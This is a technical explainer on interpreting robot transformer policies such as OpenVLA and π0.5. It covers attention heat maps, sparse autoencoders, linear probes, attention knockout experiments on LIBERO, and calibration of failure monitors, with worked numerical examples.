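# Attention analysis and sparse autoencoders for interpreting robot transformers

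## How a robot transformer works and what can be read from inside it

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for a robot. It is one kind of policy, which in robotics means any trained model that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers usually build a VLA model by taking a transformer already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of people guiding robots through tasks. The same network can then attempt many tasks, such as picking up a bowl, opening a drawer or turning on a stove, depending on the instruction.

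Such a network is hard to inspect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, contrast it with a traditional robot, whose engineers can examine the kinematic and control models that produced a bad movement. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy had the wrong position for the bowl or closed the gripper too early, and the two faults need different repairs. Researchers therefore study the numbers that the network computes between the image and the movement, to explain what the policy does and, more recently, to raise a warning while the robot is still moving.

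### One control step

Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a bowl and a plate, and a person types "put the bowl on the plate". Several times a second, the control software gives the policy the newest camera image and the same sentence, and the policy returns the next movement.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released model of the same name. Its vision encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small projector network converts these vectors to the format in which a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, represents words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that the patch vectors and the instruction then form one sequence. Each position in the sequence is a token, so a patch showing the bowl's rim is one token and the word "plate" is another.

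The sequence passes through 32 layers. Each token has a running vector of 4096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that vector instead of replacing it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. An activation is the vector that a layer computes at a token. A bowl patch already contains a good deal of information when it enters the first layer, because the vision encoder combines two pretrained networks, DINOv2, which supplies spatial detail, and SigLIP, which supplies more of the meaning of what the image shows. The encoder does not receive the instruction, so image and instruction are combined only in the language model's layers, where attention lets the tokens that produce the action draw on both patches and words.

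Each robot action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing. A language model can only output entries from its vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents the numbers as vocabulary entries, called action tokens. It divides the range of each number, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 bins and overwrites the 256 least used entries of Llama's vocabulary with these bins. If a sideways movement ranges from −1 to 1, one bin covers about 0.008. The model produces seven action tokens one after another, the arm moves, and the camera takes a new image. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Several studies use a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the action vocabulary with a small network that outputs continuous numbers.

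The company Physical Intelligence instead built π0.5 with two transformers side by side, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *π0.5*. The first is a vision-language backbone of 2 billion parameters and width 2048, which processes the image patches, the instruction and the robot's own joint positions. The second, called the action expert, has 300 million parameters and width 1024, and was already used in the earlier model described in *π0* (2024). It has 50 action positions, one for each of the next 50 movements, which together are called a chunk. The expert generates the chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and changes them in ten small steps, each in a direction the network predicts, until they form a usable movement. On the company's home robots, which receive 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second of motion. In simulation, Swann, McGranahan and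 colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, let the robot execute five of the 50 movements before running the model again on a new image.

These designs determine what a researcher can record. In OpenVLA, action tokens pass through the same layers, at the same width, as image patches and words. In π0.5, the backbone and the action expert interact only through attention, and the expert's tokens can attend to the backbone's but not the reverse. Changing the expert's activations therefore cannot alter the backbone's representation of the current image, except indirectly by moving the arm and so changing the next image. The expert also runs ten times per chunk, so each action position has ten different activations at every layer, and researchers have to choose which to analyse.

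The volume of data is a problem in either model. An OpenVLA sequence of about 280 tokens, at 32 layers and 4096 numbers per token, yields roughly 37 million numbers for one arm movement. Most methods reduce the data either by following the attention weights, which record where information came from, or by looking for directions in the activations, which may record what the information is.

### LIBERO and its brittleness

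Much of the evidence about the insides of VLA models comes from one set of simulated table-top tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced them as a benchmark for lifelong learning, in which a robot learns a succession of tasks, and included a program that can generate any number of tasks. Most VLA studies use four fixed suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the item to pick up, Goal varies what the robot has to do in a single scene, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks with several steps. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with the policy in control from start to finish. The simulator counts it as a success if the objects reach the required state within the time limit.

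Current policies succeed in more than 90% of these rollouts, but the figure overstates what they can do. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success conditions as the training tasks, with only slight shifts in the starting layout. When they moved the target object further, success fell to zero beyond a displacement of 0.2 units for OpenVLA and the earlier π0, and beyond roughly 0.4 for π0.5. The arm went to the object's old position. When they removed the object altogether, the gripper closed on air. Grant and colleagues describe the same weakness in a test where they moved a basket five centimetres to the left and the policy put a can of soup on the floor.

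Some changes to a scene lower the success rate far more than others. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied one aspect of the scene at a time and obtained the following success rates, in per cent.

| Policy | Original | New background | Reworded instruction | Changed layout | Moved camera | Changed robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
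| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |

The layout column combines two changes: adding objects to the table and moving the target object. For several policies, including π0, the extra objects reduced performance only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a great deal. These policies can evidently single out the right object among distractors when it is in its usual place, but they perform poorly when it is somewhere else.

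Success rates have improved since. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, its strongest baseline. Viewpoint shifts and large scene rearrangements remain difficult for the new model.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised action sequences and layouts. This summarises the behaviour reasonably well but does not establish the mechanism. When the arm reaches for the bowl's old position, the policy may contain no information about the new position, or it may contain an accurate estimate that has no effect on the movement. The success rate is the same in both cases, and only measurements inside the network can distinguish them.

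### From attention weights to a heat map

Attention is the one part of a transformer that comes with a ready-made picture. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Within a head, every token has three vectors, all of them learned linear functions of its residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which token *i* reads from token *j* is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d)

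where *d* is the length of the query vector (256 in π0.5, so that the divisor is 16) and the sum runs over all tokens that *i* may read from. The head's output at token *i* is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. After one more linear map, the layer adds it to the residual stream.

In a simple example, an action token can read from only four patches: one on the bowl, one on the plate and two on bare table. If the scaled products of query and key are 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so about three fifths of what this head passes to the action token comes from the bowl patch.

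To make a heat map for a full image, a researcher takes one action token's row of attention weights and keeps the 256 entries for image patches. The researcher then arranges them in a 16-by-16 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. The procedure is nearly identical for π0.5, because the action positions in the expert attend directly to the patch tokens in the backbone.

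The appearance of an attention map depends on which layers and heads it shows and how its colours are scaled. OpenVLA has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single action token has 1,024 maps, and a published map is either one selected from these or an average over many. The weights in each map sum to one over all tokens, including words as well as image patches. If the colour scale runs from the lowest patch weight to the highest, a map in which the patches receive a tenth of the total weight looks as vivid as one in which they receive all of it.

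A more basic difficulty is that the attention weight shows how much of a value vector reaches the action token, but not what the vector contains. The vision encoder and the layers after it mix information between patches, so the token at a bowl patch may also carry information about the plate, the gripper or the whole scene. A bright spot on the bowl is therefore a clue to where the policy gets its information, which researchers can test by blocking the connection and checking whether the robot moves differently.

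### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of an activation vector rarely stands for one thing, such as the bowl's distance from the gripper. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to superposition, meaning that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each quantity is spread over many coordinates and shares them with other quantities. The usual working assumption is that every quantity has its own direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles to one another.

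For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates but represents three quantities, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. If only the third quantity is present, at strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Reading the second coordinate as the second quantity then gives 0.8, when the true value is zero. The arrangement still works as long as few quantities are present at once, because most combinations then remain distinguishable.

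A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. The people who train it record activations from the policy and fit the SAE to them, without labels and without changing the policy. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of weights *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

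Here W, b and c are learned numbers, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and each direction dᵢ has length one. A direction together with its weight is a feature, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

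Suppose the activation is (1.1, 0.4) and the dictionary holds the three directions above. The first and second directions reconstruct the activation exactly with weights 1.1 and 0.4. The first and third also reconstruct it exactly, with weights 0.8 and 0.5, since 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, 0.4). Both pairs use two features, but the penalty is lower for the first and third directions because their weights add up to 1.3 rather than 1.5. The second and third directions would need a negative weight, which ReLU rules out. An encoder can compute the lower-penalty weights in one step. With b set to zero and rows (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (0, 1.25) in W, it computes 0.8, about −1.07 and 0.5, and ReLU turns the middle value into zero.

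The penalty also pushes the weights slightly below their exact values. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is lowest at weights of about 0.77 and 0.47, because shrinking the weights this much reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. SAEs therefore tend to lose a little of every activation. Some variants avoid this by allowing a fixed number of active features instead of using a penalty.

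The penalty in this example selected the description with the smaller total, but that does not guarantee that the policy itself computes with those two directions. If the policy had combined the first two quantities, the SAE's answer would have been wrong. Researchers trust the method mainly because its features often have recognisable meanings. For instance, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a feature in the image model CLIP that responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina.

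In a robot policy, a feature's meaning depends partly on which tokens it is active at. A feature active at the action tokens just before the gripper closes means something different from one active at the image patches that show the bowl. Some studies lose this information because they average the activations of many tokens into one vector before training the SAE.

### Present, readable and used

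A feature may be active whenever the gripper nears the bowl. Concluding from this that the policy uses the feature to grasp takes two further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a signal is present, meaning that some program, however complex, could compute it from the activations. The bowl's position is present in the camera image, and therefore in the first layer's activations. The same is true of nearly everything visible, so we learn little about the policy from knowing that a signal is present.

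A stronger claim is that a linear probe can read the signal. A linear probe is a formula of the form w·x + b that a researcher fits to recorded activations to predict some known quantity. The formula is too simple to do much computing itself, so its success suggests that the network already represents the quantity in a usable form. But the probe may be tracking something else. In LIBERO, the bowl hardly moves between training episodes of the same task, so a probe for the bowl's position can score well by detecting which task is running. Grant and colleagues raise a similar concern about SAE features, because an object and its location vary together in the training data.

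The claim of most practical interest is that the policy uses the signal to act, and an accurate probe can mislead about this. Grant and colleagues compared policies under correct instructions, empty instructions and several kinds of altered instructions. A linear probe on the late layers of each language-capable policy identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of rollouts with no instruction, against 100% with the correct one. On the Goal suite, where a single scene allows many tasks, the same policy's success rate fell from 98% to 12% when the instruction was missing. How much the policy depends on the instruction therefore varies with the scene and can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

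Only an intervention can establish use. The researcher changes the activation while the policy runs, leaves the image and the instruction alone, and observes what the robot does. Stevens and colleagues set out a careful procedure for doing this with an SAE. They encode the activation, note the error of the reconstruction, change the weight of one feature, decode, and add the error back. The last step ensures that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. Written out, everything but the edit cancels:

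x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the earlier example, raising the weight of the third feature from 0.5 to 2 adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation and moves it from (1.1, 0.4) to (2.0, 1.6). Steering means adding a direction in this way or holding a feature at a chosen value. If someone has labelled the feature "arm moves down", steering can test that label by checking whether the arm then moves down.

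If changing a feature alters the robot's behavior, the result still needs a comparison, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction will alter it. The standard control is a change of the same size in a random direction. If the behavior stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the feature or may encode the same information in several others.

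### Unfamiliar states, failures and alarms

Monitoring uses these internal signals during a rollout to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) states or failures, which are easy to confuse. An OOD state is a situation unlike those in the policy's training data. A failure is a rollout that does not complete the task.

A policy can succeed in OOD conditions and fail in familiar ones. With unfamiliar textures on the table and walls, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 92.4% of the rollouts that Fei and colleagues ran. In the original scenes, which closely match the training data, it succeeded in 97.1%, and the other 2.9% failed even though nothing was unfamiliar at the start. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such failures to small movement errors that build up over a long task. Some of these errors may later lead the robot into an unfamiliar state, for example when it knocks the bowl over, but by then the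 task has already gone wrong.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes perfectly can still be close to useless for detecting failures. On 1,000 rollouts with new textures, a perfect OOD detector would raise 1,000 warnings, 924 of them for robots that are about to succeed. On 1,000 rollouts in the original scenes, it would raise no warnings and miss 29 failures.

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes on which it gives a warning. This rate depends on the threshold above which the monitor's score triggers a warning. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose three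 failed episodes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four successful ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed episode scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. For an OOD detector, the calculation compares unfamiliar episodes with normal ones.

A good AUROC is not enough for a usable alarm, which also needs a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three failures but raises a false alarm on one of four successes, while a threshold of 0.85 raises no false alarms but catches only one failure. On a real robot, someone has to choose the threshold before the next rollout.

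Conformal calibration is a rule for making it. The operator decides on an acceptable false-alarm rate, collects a number of successful rollouts that played no part in building the monitor, and records the highest score that each of them reached. The highest score is the relevant one because a monitor that checks every step can give a false alarm at any of them. With *n* rollouts and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, where

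k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 39 successful rollouts and a target of 5%, k = 40 × 0.95 = 38. The operator sorts the 39 scores from low to high, takes the 38th, and lets the monitor sound whenever a new rollout exceeds it.

This reasoning does not assume any particular distribution of scores. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 39, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 39th or 40th, which has a 2 in 40, or 5%, chance of happening. The rule requires at least 19 rollouts. With 19, the threshold is the highest score, and with 18, it would have to be the 19th score, which does not exist.

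The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 39 rollouts the operator might have collected. The true rate for a particular set varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, so an unlucky operator could easily get a rate of 8 or 9%. The rule also doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch, which depends entirely on how well the score separates failures from successes. The guarantee on false alarms covers only rollouts from the same conditions as the calibration set. A new table, a moved camera or a different kitchen can raise the scores of successful rollouts as well as failed ones, and the false-alarm rate may then rise well above 5%.

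## Attention maps and attention blocking in π0.5 and OpenVLA

*Learning Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion End-to-End with Cross-Modal Transformers* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes an early attention map from a robot transformer. The team trained a policy for a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning in simulation, then ran it in hallways with boxes and in a forest. The policy takes no instruction. Its input is one token for the state of the body, including joint angles and recent actions, and 16 tokens for a four-by-four grid of regions in a depth camera's view. The map shows how strongly the body token attends to each region in the second of two layers. On rugged terrain, the strongest attention alternates between the goal and the ground near the robot.

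VLA papers now often print attention maps to show that a new training method has worked. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) describes a policy of about half a billion parameters that is trained first to fill in missing parts of robot recordings, either the actions or the later observations, and only then to act. The paper compares this policy's attention maps with those of a version that skipped the first stage. In two manipulation sequences, the two-stage policy's attention follows the object, the gripper and the place where they touch. The other version's attention is more diffuse and often falls on the robot's body. The paper calls the maps qualitative and does not treat them as causal evidence. That caution is warranted, because the comparison covers only two sequences and the extra training changed much more in the network than its attention.

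### Choices behind a heat map

Someone has to select from the many maps that a policy's layers and heads produce, or combine them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LatBot*, select the most compact one. They had trained π0.5's vision-language backbone to reproduce summaries of motion that another model had learned from a million videos of robots and human hands, and they wanted to see what this did to the backbone's attention. They took the weights with which the last text token reads from the image, in every layer and head. In each map they marked the patches above the average weight and grouped adjoining marked patches into regions. They then computed the spatial entropy

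H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is region *i*'s share of the marked patches. A map with one region has an entropy of zero, and a map with regions of 30 and 10 patches has an entropy of about 0.56. The published figure shows the map with the lowest entropy for each model and task.

In these maps, the retrained model's strongest attention falls on the object the task requires, which is less often true of the original π0.5. The selection rule guarantees a compact map but does not use the target's position, so this agreement shows that the retrained backbone has at least one head that attends to the right object in these scenes. The maps don't show whether that head affects the robot's movement, and they start from a text token, not from the action expert's tokens. The rule can also select a different head for each model, and a head that puts almost all its weight on one irrelevant patch would also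 get an entropy of zero. On a real arm, the retrained policy had an average success rate of 63.3%, against 20.7% for π0.5, but this does not show that better-placed attention caused the improvement.

Researchers also have to combine the maps of several action tokens. Suppose the gripper token puts a weight of 0.7 on the rim of a bowl and the other six tokens each put 0.05 there. The average is 0.14 and the maximum is 0.7, so the rim looks faint in the averaged map and bright in the maximum map. Averaging over heads can likewise obscure a head with an unusual attention pattern.

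Some maps weight attention by its effect on the output. For each connection, the researcher calculates how fast a chosen output changes as the attention weight changes, then multiplies this rate by the weight. If a bowl patch has a weight of 0.61 and a rate of 0.1, while a plate patch has a weight of 0.22 and a rate of 2, the products are 0.06 and 0.44, so the plate appears brighter. This method comes closer to measuring causal effects than raw attention does, but it only covers very small changes in the weights. The map also depends on the chosen output, so the map for sideways movement may differ from the one for closing the gripper.

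Attention rollout, which is unrelated to a robot's rollout, traces information through several layers. Suppose an action token places 0.1 of its attention on an image patch of a bowl and 0.9 on the word "bowl", and in the layer before, the word placed 0.6 of its attention on the same patch. The patch's direct share is 0.1 and its share through the word is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 0.64. A map of the last layer alone would show 0.1. The full method does this for all tokens by adding a term to each layer's attention matrix for what each token keeps in its residual stream, then multiplying the matrices of successive layers. It still ignores the contents of the value vectors and what the feed-forward networks do.

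### Where the attention falls

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, measured attention maps instead of judging them by eye. They ran π0.5 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and, at each step, averaged the attention from the action positions to the image patches. The simulator knows which patches show the robot and which show the objects of the task, and these patches form a mask M. With aⱼ for the attention on patch *j* and H for the tenth of the patches with the highest attention, the measures are

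mass = Σⱼ∈M aⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

IoU₉₀ = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

and the peak-hit rate, which is the share of steps at which the single brightest patch lies in the mask. IoU stands for "intersection over union".

These measures can disagree. For example, the robot and objects might cover five of an image's 20 patches, and these five form the mask. In one map, one mask patch has the highest weight, 0.30, the other four have 0.05 each, and one background patch has 0.20. The mass is 0.5, the peak is a hit, and the IoU is 1/6 because only one of the top two patches lies in the mask. In another map, the five mask patches have between 0.12 and 0.14 each, and the same background patch has the highest weight, 0.20. The mass rises to 0.65 and the IoU is still 1/6, but the peak is a miss.

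The two policies differ in much the same way over full rollouts.

| Policy | Mass, robot and objects | IoU₉₀, objects only | IoU₉₀, robot and objects | Peak hits, robot and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

OpenVLA's attention has a sharp peak, which is on the robot or a task object in 96% of steps. In π0.5, slightly more of the total attention falls on these regions, but it is spread out, and the patch with the most attention is elsewhere in more than a third of steps. The 96% figure includes peaks on the robot's arm, so it doesn't measure how often OpenVLA's attention peaks on the object.

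These values are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the masks cover. Uniform attention would give a mass equal to the mask's share of the image. If the mask covered 30% of 256 patches, the IoU could be at most about 0.34, because H contains only 26 patches, and 26 random patches would give about 0.08. IoUs of 0.20 and 0.22 would then be well above chance.

Most LIBERO-10 tasks have two parts, so Shi and colleagues also compared attention in the first and second halves of each rollout. In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention moved from the stove to the pot. They take this as a sign that the policies track the task's structure over time. A simpler explanation would be that attention follows the gripper, which is near the stove in the first half and near the pot in the second.

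### Blocking attention while the policy runs

Attention knockout tests whether behaviour depends on a connection. The researcher adds a very large negative number to the scaled product of query and key before the exponential in the attention formula, which makes that connection's weight zero. The other weights grow so that they still sum to one. In the earlier four-patch example, blocking the bowl raises the weight on the plate from 0.22 to 0.58 and the weight on each patch of bare table from 0.08 to 0.21. The image, the instruction and the network's parameters stay the same.

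Shi and colleagues blocked attention during prefill, when the network processes the image and text before producing an action, and during generation, when the action tokens attend to the result. In both policies, each generation block cuts the action tokens off from either the image or the text. The prefill blocks differ because the policies combine image and text differently. In π0.5's backbone, image patches and words can attend to each other, and the block cuts both directions. In OpenVLA, each token can attend only to earlier tokens and the image comes first, so the patches never attend to the instruction, and the block stops the prompt from attending to the image.

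The table gives success rates in per cent when the block covers all layers, with 200 rollouts for each suite.

| Policy | Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | actions to all text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | actions to instruction words only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
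| π0.5 | image and text to each other (prefill) | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | image and text to each other, and actions to all text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | actions to all text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | prompt to image (prefill) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without access to the image during generation, π0.5 fails almost every time, while OpenVLA still completes 44% of the Spatial tasks, more than half its normal rate. If attention maps measured dependence on the image, OpenVLA should have been the more affected model, because its attention peaks on the robot or the objects far more often than π0.5's.

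The likely reason is that OpenVLA's prompt tokens already contain information from the image. They come after the patches and attend to them in all 32 layers, so an action token that attends to the prompt receives visual information indirectly. The prefill block supports this explanation, because the policy fails in every rollout even though the action tokens can still attend to the patches directly. OpenVLA therefore seems to need the indirect route through the prompt more than the direct route shown in the attention map. A block that begins with the action tokens may also leave the first of the seven numbers intact, because a model of this kind normally computes its first action token at the last position of the prompt.

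In π0.5 the mixing also runs the other way, from words into patches. Blocking the text during generation has little effect on three suites, and Shi and colleagues conclude that language has a limited role in this policy. The Goal results suggest otherwise, because that suite has ten tasks in a single scene and a policy that ignored the instruction could not reach 96.5% success. The instruction must reach the action expert by another route, most likely through the image patches, which attend to the words in the backbone. When the prefill block closes this route, success on Goal drops to 11.5%, about what a policy would achieve by guessing among the ten tasks. The action expert has little need to attend to the words directly, but the policy as a whole clearly uses them when the scene alone does not determine the task.

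LIBERO-10 is the exception among the four suites. Its success rate falls from 93.5% to 39% when the action expert cannot read any text. The instruction words account for only a small part of this loss, since blocking them alone reduces success to 86%. Success falls further, to 57.5%, when only a start marker and a line break are blocked, although neither has any meaning for the task. Those two tokens may hold information collected from the others. Alternatively, attention heads may put spare weight on them, and blocking them would then shift that weight to tokens the heads normally ignore.

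For OpenVLA, the text block covers the whole prompt, including the fixed wording around the instruction. We therefore can't tell from the 0% result whether the policy needs the instruction words or the visual information that has collected in the rest of the prompt.

Shi and colleagues then blocked windows of three, five and seven neighbouring layers, because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. In π0.5 on LIBERO-10, blocking the image at the most sensitive position reduced success to 4%, while no position was critical for text. OpenVLA had wider sensitive regions, and blocking the text reduced success to zero at several positions. They conclude that π0.5 passes visual information to its actions through a narrow range of layers and that OpenVLA spreads it across a wider range.

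### What a knockout cannot show

Policies are trained without attention blocking. Blocking makes a policy's layers average the same kinds of vectors as in training, but in proportions that are unusual for the policy. A failure may result more from this change than from the loss of information.

Blocking attention in π0.5 can cause failures even when the task doesn't require the blocked information. On LIBERO-10, stopping image and text tokens from attending to each other reduces success from 93.5% to zero, but also cutting off the action expert from the text raises it back to 71.5%. The second block removes information and restores none, so combining image and text cannot have been necessary for most of these rollouts. A better explanation for the drop to zero is that text tokens that haven't attended to the image are in an abnormal state and disrupt the action expert when it attends to them.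 The 71.5% success rate also shows that the instruction matters little on this suite, since no direct path from the text to the actions remains.

Shi and colleagues point out that some blocks do little damage. Averaged over the four suites, cutting the instruction words off from π0.5's action expert lowers the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, and cutting off the line break in OpenVLA lowers it by 0.4. These results show that interfering with attention doesn't always stop the robot, but they are a weak control for a block that removes hundreds of patches at once. Shi and colleagues also describe knockout as a test of whether a path is necessary under one intervention, and they warn against equating the failures it causes with failures in unfamiliar surroundings. To show that a path is sufficient, researchers would have to put activations back into a damaged run and see whether the behaviour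 returns.

### Changing the image, the instruction and the training stage

Painting over part of the image avoids abnormal attention, although the resulting images are themselves abnormal. Shi and colleagues hid either the target objects or the robot by filling their outlines with the background colour. Hiding the target reduced average success by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the robot reduced it by 56 points for π0.5 and 69 for OpenVLA, which left OpenVLA with almost no successes. This fits the earlier point about peak hits, since a good part of the information OpenVLA uses from the image is apparently the position of its own arm.

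π0.5 lost 53 points when the gripper was covered with background colour but only 7 when it was covered with black, presumably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is. The policy seems to rely much more on the gripper's location than on its appearance. An attention map cannot show which of the two the policy relies on, because the same patches would be bright in either case.

Changing words in the instruction had less consistent effects. In seven LIBERO-10 tasks, Shi and colleagues replaced the name of one object with another, such as "moka pot" with "frypan". Success fell from 75% or 90% to 30% in three tasks. In the other four, it rose or changed by at most ten percentage points. They interpret the small changes as a sign that the policy often carries out the original task regardless of the edited instruction. A later section describes experiments with counterfactual prompts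 that examine this more closely.

They also compared the backbones at three stages: before any robot training, after general robot training and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA),

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y contain the activations of two networks for the same samples, one sample per row, with the average subtracted. The value is 1 if both networks arrange the samples in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. In π0.5, robot training changed the text representations most. In OpenVLA, the text representations stayed similar, and those of the image and of image and text together changed more. CKA detects that a representation has changed but not what it now contains. Shi and colleagues averaged the activations over tokens first and did not compare their values with a baseline from shuffled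 data, so these results are best treated as background to the knockouts.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had argued about attention maps before the maps became common in robotics. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions. The attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that left the output almost unchanged. It is hard to see how an attention map could explain an answer if a conflicting map fits the same answer.

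Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so swapping in different weights for a single input does not give a model that training would produce. They instead trained complete alternative models to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. A simpler network that had to use attention weights from one of these models performed better with the original's weights than with an alternative's. They also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible.

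The results for OpenVLA support a limited form of the objection. Its attention map correctly shows where the action tokens attend, and the policy does depend on the image. But the strength of this direct attention poorly predicts how much the policy loses when it is blocked, because the same information also reaches the action tokens indirectly. The problem also occurs in recurrent networks with one attention layer, where each word's vector already includes information from its neighbours, but it is much larger in a transformer with 32 layers.

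Attention maps are still an easy way to generate hypotheses. Both policies direct more than half of their image attention to the robot and the task objects, and hiding either stops them from working in most cases. Some uses of attention maps don't require an explanation of the policy's behavior. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when attention departs from its usual pattern only requires that the pattern differ between successful and failed rollouts.

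In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), Park, Park and colleagues tried to confirm an explanation based on attention by blocking attention. Their policy predicts both the next movements and the next image. In PushT, a simple two-dimensional task, it pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. At every step it also receives the most similar moment from a store of demonstrations in which a differently shaped pusher does the task. Adding these retrieved moments raised success at seven unfamiliar goal angles from 6.0% to 34.9%. To measure attention to a region, they divided the average weight inside it by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the region receives average attention. Unlike attention mass, this ratio corrects for the region's area.

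At layer 10, the action tokens attended to the block in the retrieved frames about five times as much as they would if attention were uniform. At layer 15, attention was strongest at the policy's predicted endpoint for its movement in the current camera view, at 3.9 times the uniform level. In a version of the policy trained without retrieval, attention stayed close to the uniform level throughout. Park and colleagues infer that the policy first processes the retrieved plan and then forms its own version of it.

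They tested this by blocking the attention from actions to retrieved frames at one layer at a time. With the goal at −60°, they repeated five successful rollouts. Blocking at layer 10 made two of them fail, and blocking at layer 15 also made two fail. They also repeated five failed rollouts with the block at layer 10, and two succeeded. The retrieved frames evidently influence the movement, but at this angle the block at layer 10 led to as many new successes as new failures. These counts are also hard to interpret because the rollouts were chosen by their outcome. If the policy's movements contain any randomness, some successful rollouts will fail and some failed ones will succeed when repeated without a block. The evidence is weakest for layer 15, where the highest attention peak was in the current camera view, which they did not block.

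## Steering robots with single neurons and linear directions

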